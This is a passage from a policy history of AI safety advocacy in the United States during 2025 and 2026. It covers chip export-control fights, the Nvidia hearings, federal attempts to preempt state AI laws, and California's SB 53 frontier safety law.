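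Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the paper does draw a line, at the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also denied that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Another critic, David Abecassis, had warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years.

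Much depends on that estimate, which was a forecast about something nobody had yet seen. The line would also be hard to observe, because companies already use AI in their research and a foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish heavy assistance from full autonomy.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues made a different objection: abandoning an AI project is about as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Their reply is fair, but it supports the case for delay more than the case for deterrence. They hope MAIM will hold for "some years", until states can move to a system they can verify. They want sabotage to give states time to reach an agreement, which is much the same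 thing other safety advocates want from export controls.

### Alexander's estimate of what rules and chips are worth

Opponents of safety rules often say that regulation would let China win the AI race. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the safety field, responded with *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted the idea of a race for the sake of argument and estimated how much each policy would change the American lead in computing power.

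The rules he had in mind were transparency laws such as California's and tests for dangerous abilities. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work itself. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay mattered more, and suggested 1 percent instead. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expected to be the next demands.

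Alexander put the American lead in total computing power at about ten to one. If training became 2 percent more expensive, a company that could have built a model ten times the size of China's best could build one about 9.8 times the size. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a 2 percent increase in cost would shorten that lead by three to six days. Even a 10 percent increase, which he considered in case his estimate was badly wrong, would shorten it by only two weeks to a month.

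For chips he relied on projections by the think tank IFP of how much computing power each country would add in 2026.

| Export policy | Computing power the US adds for each unit China adds |
|---|---|
| No smuggling and no sales of advanced chips | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| The US allows sales of advanced chips to China | About 1.7 |

By this account, export policy matters far more than any safety rule under discussion. Alexander used this difference to accuse some opponents of inconsistency. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, had warned that regulation would make the US lose the AI race to China, while he was working to loosen the chip export controls.

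The comparison sets a total, the ten-to-one lead, against the yearly additions in the table. One year of open sales would not cut the total lead to 1.7 to one, though several years might come close. But the gap between the two policies is so wide that correcting for this does not change how he ranks them.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, accepts most of Scott's premises but disputes his figure of 1 to 2 percent. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but the reply argues that it slows the company down by far more than that. Safety rules could similarly slow an AI company, where speed matters most. Rules also tend to grow, as they did in banking after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

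The reply also disputes Alexander's view that China was content to stay a year or two behind and concentrate on applications because its leaders did not really believe in superintelligence. It points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does believe in it, and that the Chinese government can redirect a lot of money quickly if it changes its mind. The reply counts 1,024 possible futures by combining five uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control, and concludes that Alexander is right in only some of them.

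The point about friction is sound, and Alexander's figure for it is based on a few conversations. But the reply includes no alternative estimate. Rules would have to delay American companies by something like a year to matter as much as open chip sales, and publishing a safety plan is unlikely to do that. According to the reply, chip embargoes are also "probably good", so that half of Alexander's argument is undisputed. It was the half that helped safety organizations most in Washington, because they could say they took the race more seriously than the people who accused them of losing it.

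### Losses in 2025 and early 2026

Safety organizations were a small part of the campaign for controls. They asked for tighter limits in their March 2025 submissions, while IFP supplied numbers and senators such as Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the bills. Alexander mentions a Washington Examiner article that gave "effective altruists" credit for some of the strongest ones. (Effective altruism is a movement about doing the most good, and many people and donors in the safety field come from it.)

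Smuggling gave supporters of the controls their most concrete argument. Chips reached China through third countries, especially Singapore and Malaysia, and by IFP's figures smuggling alone cut the American advantage in new computing power by two-thirds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, had about $50 million a year for its work on chips. Supporters also faced opposition from Nvidia, the most valuable company in America. Alexander quotes the researcher Steven Adler, who found "widespread fear" among think tank staff who published work against Nvidia's interests.

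Supporters of chip export controls suffered their first defeat in May 2025, when the administration scrapped Biden's AI diffusion rule. The rule had sorted countries into tiers and limited chip sales to many of them, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Sacks complained that it ran to almost 200 pages and kept even close partners from adopting American technology. He thought the United States would win by exporting its technology until the world ran on it.

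Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the final defense bill. Banks later said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule allowing case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best, which supporters of controls had wanted to keep in the United States. Banks's office said the rule included the core principles of his bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks had reason to describe the rule favorably, because his own bill had failed.

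### The 2026 defense bill and the Nvidia hearings

Supporters tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that three bipartisan chip bills were on their way into the Senate's version and that China's embassy had warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. By September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to weaken or remove the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), in what looked like a repeat of 2025.

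Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought Nvidia chips, and federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been illegally rerouted to China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the administration itself had approved huge sales to Chinese companies.

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia said it had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

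Shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to put the three bills in the final defense package. He had not signaled support before, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the bills in the most detail, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

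| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
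| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allied countries to align their own rules |

None of these measures was law by 5 December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of them up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted its funding.

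Even if all three pass, supporters will have won less than one would think from the headlines. The ban on the best chips would block the sales that IFP projected would hurt the American lead most, but it would expire after 18 months unless Congress renewed it, and H200 sales would remain possible. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act by replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get permission. The Chip Security Act may be the most useful of the three for safety organizations, because a future treaty would also need a system for locating chips.

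It is unclear how much of this the organizations caused. The Senate's text included the bills four months before Huang resigned, so the scandal did not create them. But Scott changed his position only after the scandal, and nothing think tanks published in 2025 had been enough to overcome Nvidia's lobbying.

Lawmakers also mostly gave the hawks' reasons. In his opening statement, Scott spoke of a race that will have a winner and of American "sovereignty and dominance", and never mentioned AI as a danger in itself (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for reining in AI development but treated that as a separate question on which people might disagree. The AI OVERWATCH Act even orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy",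 so a safety organization that supports the bill also supports a plan to win the race. Export law also applies to more than chips, and in 2026 the administration used it against an Anthropic model.

### Objections to the race argument

Some of the sharpest critics of the diffusion rule's repeal share the field's worries about AI. One is the blogger Zvi (2025), who wrote *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* in May 2025. He disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, but wrote that a government with that priority should at least "try and actually win it".

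Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He thought that people in the field, having reasoned that a race was likely, became annoyed with anyone who failed to race properly, and ended up pushing the world toward the outcome they feared. He compared this to an old joke about an engineer sentenced to the guillotine. The blade stops short for the two prisoners before him, and they go free, but when his turn comes, the engineer tells the executioners he can see what is wrong.

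Another commenter defended Zvi's logic, saying that he was showing readers who want a race that they should support chip controls too. Zvi himself supports controls because he thinks nobody should be building superintelligence soon. The defense is correct, and it describes what most safety organizations were doing in Washington, but it doesn't answer Ngo's concern about what else the audience takes from the argument. A senator persuaded that America must win the race may later vote against a pause for the same reason.

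A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, went further than Ngo. He welcomed American mistakes that slow AI down, even some that help other countries, because he doubted that China would race on its own. He admitted that the best argument against his view was that a ban on dangerous research would be easier to enforce if the West controlled the chips.

In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, Zilan Qian argues that the label damages safety work in China and elsewhere. American researchers tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assume the colleagues will approve or even help, but the colleagues see the controls as a way for one country to hold another back. A government that has just lost access to chips is also less likely to take safety advice from the country that cut it off.

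*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by someone who works on the controls, concedes much of this, including that nobody should expect Chinese help, because controls create winners and losers and people will always disagree about who should have the chips. But it maintains that risk is lower when fewer actors have powerful AI, whatever the motives of the hawks who also support controls. It also says controls and cooperation can coexist if different institutions handle them. For example, RAND could work on chips while METR or the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI talks to Chinese developers.

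The two essays differ less over policy than their titles suggest. The reply even proposes that the United States stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous uses. By December 2026, Congress was moving in the opposite direction with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which targets that kind of remote access. Safety advocates helped build support for controls, but they had little say over which version the hawks chose.

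International relations scholars raise a broader objection. National security differs from international security because one state can make itself safer by making others less safe, and they usually respond. An American attempt at lasting dominance in AI could push China to build its own supply chain, unite other countries against the United States, and raise the risk of a crisis between nuclear powers. The lead might also be too short to achieve what its supporters hope for. These objections do not rule out export controls, which a government can combine with negotiations, but they are a reason not to present them as a route to permanent American control. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly predicts that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance.

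Transformer asks who benefits from the story of an AI race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American technology would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state safety bill would let China take the lead. This history also includes Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and Schmidt chaired the commission that called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

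Transformer also doubts that China is racing toward AGI. China's main AI plan is about spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its newest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not gathered computing power into one large project. This is decent evidence of official priorities in early 2026 but weaker evidence of what China would do with more chips, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI.

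The idea of a US-China AI race can support opposite chip policies. Anthropic used it to argue for export controls, while Nvidia and David Sacks used it to argue for sales. It also weakens the people in China whom safety organizations most need as partners. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI action plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

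## The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws

Safety organizations opposed a federal ban on state AI laws alongside children's groups, unions, musicians and Republican governors, whereas in the chip campaign they had been junior partners of the China hawks. With the federal reporting duty gone, new binding rules for AI developers were most likely to come from the states, and California, New York and Illinois later wrote some for frontier AI. Between May 2025 and March 2026, supporters of a federal ban tried to stop the states through a budget bill, the annual defense bill, an executive order and a proposal for a new federal law.

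### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill, with a clause barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause covered laws on "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as MacKenzie reported in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. That would include frontier safety laws and rules on hiring software or rent-setting algorithms. The House exempted criminal laws, and states could still pass laws that helped AI spread. The clause contained no federal safety rules.

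Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who sponsored the moratorium in the Senate, made it a condition of federal funding. States would have to refrain from regulating AI to receive part of an extra $500 million for BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program for building broadband networks.

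Opponents disagreed about how much funding a state would risk. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) read the final drafts as threatening only states that took the new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Cruz's revised text probably endangered grants from the whole program. Either way, the plan put the most pressure on poorer rural states, while California and New York could give up the money and keep their laws.

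That may be one reason so many Republicans in state government objected. Gundani (2025), in *AI Regulation and Federalism*, counts 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 attorneys general among the critics. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, evidently written by the committee's Democrats, quotes the Teamsters union, the National Conference of State Legislatures and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It also quotes Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns for frontier safety laws, but the quote is about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly. Only Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his objection on how powerful AI might soon become. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that a ten-year ban with no federal plan would leave nobody able to act.

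Americans for Responsible Innovation also talked mainly about everyday harms. With the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, it collected more than 25,000 signatures against the moratorium in two weeks. Its president, Brad Carson, said the moratorium could destroy transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. The petition's organizers cited a survey in which 81 percent of voters agreed that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The question mentioned AI's risks and fast pace, so the figure probably overstates how many would have objected unprompted.

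At the end of June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. They cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including those on child safety, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

On 30 June more than 130 organizations told the Senate's leaders in a letter that this condition made the exemptions close to worthless. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Because it burdens AI on purpose, it would probably fail to meet the condition. The organizations added that many states with AI laws would turn down a share of $500 million, which would leave the patchwork of state laws intact. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list of signatories, which also included the Future of Life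 Institute. Nearly all the others worked on other issues, such as child protection, civil rights, labor or music.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the same day. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist early in his first term, and other populist conservatives had pressed her to drop it. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress needed to pass laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state AI laws. All three groups had people lobbying for them, so it is unclear from her statement whose pressure mattered most.

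The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike it because without Blackburn he no longer had the support he needed, so the margin is poor evidence of how many senators opposed a ban. The Center for American Progress, which wanted the moratorium to fail, attributed its defeat to bad drafting and the convoluted changes needed to satisfy the budget rules. Cruz promised to try again.

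### The 2025 defense bill

In mid-November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defense bill to preempt state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the attempt.

The opponents had done this before, and they responded the next day with a letter to Congress from more than 250 organizations (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized the letter, and the signatories included Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. They warned of abuses ranging from rent-setting to civil rights violations. They also warned of cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons, the dangers that safety organizations cared about most, but listed these last.

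On 25 November, 36 attorneys general made a similar appeal through the National Association of Attorneys General. Thirty-two came from states, including Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, and the rest from territories and the District of Columbia. As examples of state laws they wanted to save, they cited laws on deepfakes, spam calls, voter deception and rents, but none on frontier AI.

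Scalise gave up in early December and conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance of child-safety groups, Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. They agreed on little except that Congress should not block state rules without a strong federal alternative. According to the article, the industry had also united its opponents by first demanding almost no regulation. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had visited the White House shortly before Trump's endorsement. By the end, even Leamer supported a broader federal framework than the industry would have accepted six months earlier.

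Transformer concluded that preemption without a federal substitute was "dead in the water". That was true in Congress for the rest of that year, but within about ten days Trump tried to get much the same result without it.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. It did not purport to cancel those laws, which a president cannot do. Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, found a weakness in nearly all of the order's instructions to agencies.

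| Who must act | Instruction | Weakness, according to Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | The Supreme Court rarely strikes down state laws that treat local and outside businesses alike |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from those states | Congress set a formula for the money and did not make it depend on AI laws |
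| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that would replace state transparency laws | The commission regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service |
| Federal Trade Commission | Argue that the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides some state laws | A policy statement generally cannot preempt a law, and Colorado's law did not require AI to produce false results |
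| White House advisers | Propose a federal law that would preempt state laws | It has no effect unless Congress passes it |

The lawsuits were supposed to rely mainly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. Supporters cite a 1970 Supreme Court case about Arizona cantaloupes, which lets courts strike down a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But in 2023 the court ruled that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor local businesses. To strike down New York's frontier safety law on the older test, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits were too small to justify its burden on commerce. Bullock thought judges would leave that decision to New York's legislature.

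The threat to broadband money worried Bullock more. States had hoped to spend the roughly $21 billion at stake on things other than building networks. They could argue that Congress never allowed officials to withhold these funds over AI laws, and a federal court had just blocked similar conditions, related to immigration, on transport grants. But the broadband statute makes such decisions unusually hard to overturn, and even states that expected to win might prefer to avoid years of delay.

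A leaked draft had criticized California's frontier AI law and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version dropped both passages and criticized only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock called this a minor win for people concerned about AI safety, because it made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that officials would target California's law.

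### Enforcement up to December 2026

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January with a short memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department did not enter a case until 24 April, when it asked to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the Colorado law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and mortgages, but it exempted systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption authorized unconstitutional discrimination.

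After the department stepped in, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. This was probably the closest the order came to succeeding. But Polis, a Democrat, had already supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of the original law, so Colorado might well have rewritten it anyway.

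The Federal Trade Commission then voted on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws such as Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already repealed the rules in question, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

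The Justice Department next intervened in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make nude images of people. xAI sued in July. The department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no side on whether the judge should suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend it, mostly because xAI had waited three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. The judge did not consider whether the law was constitutional, so the ruling is a weak precedent for other states.

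Both cases began as private lawsuits by xAI, and neither involved a frontier safety law. By the end of November 2026, no court had yet accepted the administration's reasons for overriding state AI laws. That month the Justice Department formed another AI task force to coordinate its enforcement against criminal and other misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

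The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list of onerous laws by 11 March, but there is no good evidence that it did. Broadband officials also missed a March deadline for deciding which states would lose money, and in September they said further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay was a poorly targeted way to punish states that had regulated AI, because it also affected those that had not.

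The order may still have discouraged some legislatures. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. Many of the new laws concerned child safety and data centers, two subjects the order had said a federal law should leave to the states, though both would probably have been popular anyway. Brennen found no pattern of states holding back when they had more broadband money to lose, as would be expected if the threat to that money had worked as intended.

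Utah offers a clearer example of direct pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it in 2026, though he plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Bullock had predicted that Republican-led states would be the most reluctant to fight the administration, and the withdrawal is consistent with that prediction.

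### The March 2026 framework and the arguments over preemption

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had called for, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had opposed the order, called the proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The proposal changed no law by itself, and Bullock had thought Congress would most likely ignore whatever the White House proposed. Members of Congress began writing their own bills, including a bipartisan draft in June that combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

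The case for one national rule is stronger than the moratorium made it look. AI companies sell the same product across the country, and 50 sets of rules can contradict each other. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. States might also define AI differently. Small companies have fewer lawyers to handle these problems and might withdraw from some states. The National Small Business Association and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium for reasons like these.

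Supporters of a ban also object that California can set rules for the whole country. Its market is so large that companies tend to follow its rules nationwide, although voters in other states have no say in them. The argument is particularly strong for frontier AI, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model, or follow a separate safety plan, for each state. When safety organizations defended California's law, they were counting on developers to apply it nationwide, so they could hardly deny that it would affect the whole country.

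In his order, Trump also cited the race with China, arguing that AI companies must be free of cumbersome rules for America to dominate. The strength of this argument depends on the rules. Scott Alexander estimated that safety tests and transparency laws would shorten the American lead by days. He did not estimate the effect of every state regulating every use of AI, which could be much larger.

The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. In mid-2026 California and New York had frontier safety laws and Illinois had passed a bill, all built on a similar model. By contrast, state legislatures enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in six months and disagreed about age checks. These laws are closer to what children's groups wanted, and presidents and senators kept promising not to override them.

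Opponents of preemption most often replied that its supporters offered nothing in exchange. Congress has overridden state laws before, but usually on a narrow subject or with federal protections in their place. The Center for American Progress noted that technology companies complained about inconsistent state privacy laws after opposing federal privacy bills that would have replaced them. It also argued that conflicts between states often push Congress to act. In the 1990s, contradictory court decisions about websites' liability for what users post led Congress to pass Section 230, which settled the question. A moratorium would remove that pressure while it lasted.

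By December 2026 the two sides were closer than in the summer of 2025. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at a debate with Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's director. Butler accepted that federal law could provide consistency, as long as Congress matched the strongest state protections. All three wanted more oversight of AI but still disagreed about how strict a national standard should be and whether states could go beyond it.

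### How much safety organizations contributed

Safety organizations were among many opponents of the moratorium, and they probably did not decide the outcome. Blackburn's reversal did the most to defeat it, and the concerns she named were protecting children, artists and conservatives. Governors and attorneys general gave Republican senators a reason to vote no that was unrelated to fear of AI. Demand Progress, which does not specialize in catastrophic risk, organized the largest letter and had also campaigned against the moratorium. Even if no safety organization had taken part, Cruz would still have faced opposition from the Teamsters, Bannon and 17 Republican governors.

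AI safety groups still made a useful contribution. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode helped lead the 130 organizations whose letter explained, within days of the Cruz-Blackburn deal, why its exemptions would not work. This mattered because the deal could have split the coalition. A children's group satisfied with the child safety exemption would have had little reason to keep fighting for frontier AI laws. Lawyers such as Bullock also gave state officials grounds to doubt the executive order's threats. It is unclear how many senators or state legislators read these arguments.

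The exemptions in the proposed bans are better evidence of which groups had power. Cruz and Blackburn's text and Trump's instructions for a federal bill both exempted child safety laws, but neither exempted frontier safety laws. Children's groups had enough support in both parties to win concessions even from their opponents, while AI safety organizations needed the whole coalition to oppose any ban together.

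That was easier when the alternative was no federal rules at all. In September 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) that 26 attorneys general wanted Congress to regulate AI development immediately. Fiefia, who had signed the June 2025 letter, now wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to remain responsible for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. A federal law that divided responsibility this way could satisfy much of the coalition while overriding the state laws that safety organizations cared about most.

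## Writing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to undergo safety audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In 2025 its backers proposed SB 53, which let companies choose their own safety standards but required them to publish and follow those standards. Newsom signed it, and New York and Illinois then enacted laws that copy much of its text.

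### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a bill aimed only at the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Within four months, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute's future was in doubt.

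Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a more modest AI bill, SB 53, which had passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May. In July he rewrote it around the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. This was shrewd, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice.

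In California, outside organizations can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means that they help to draft it and lobby for it. The legislature's own analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), names three sponsors:

- Encode, which also fought the federal moratorium, had three full-time employees. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, worked on the bill.
- Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group for economic policy, had backed SB 1047 too. It and Encode had answered the veto in a joint statement with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which promised further work on legislation.
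- Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, wrote the main letter of support. The letter goes through the experts' recommendations and matches each to a clause of the bill.

Unions, Common Sense Media, the University of California and the Future of Life Institute also supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

The sponsors lost some provisions in the last weeks. The August version still required a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to LegiPlex's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, but the final version did not. An earlier version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, while the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA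 SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

Newsom probably signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 because SB 53 imposes lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down and created a state board to oversee developers, and SB 53 does neither. His objection to singling out large models cannot explain the different outcomes, because SB 53 kept the computing threshold he had questioned and added a revenue threshold, so its heaviest duties fall on even fewer companies.

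### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order had used the same figure. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Only large developers can be fined under the act.

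California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading its developer's or user's control. California enacted this definition, which covers loss of control, almost four months after Lutnick left loss of control out of CAISI's duties.

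Suppose a company earned $600 million in 2025. In early 2026 it trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. The first stage alone falls below the threshold, but the act counts both stages. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company is a large frontier developer.

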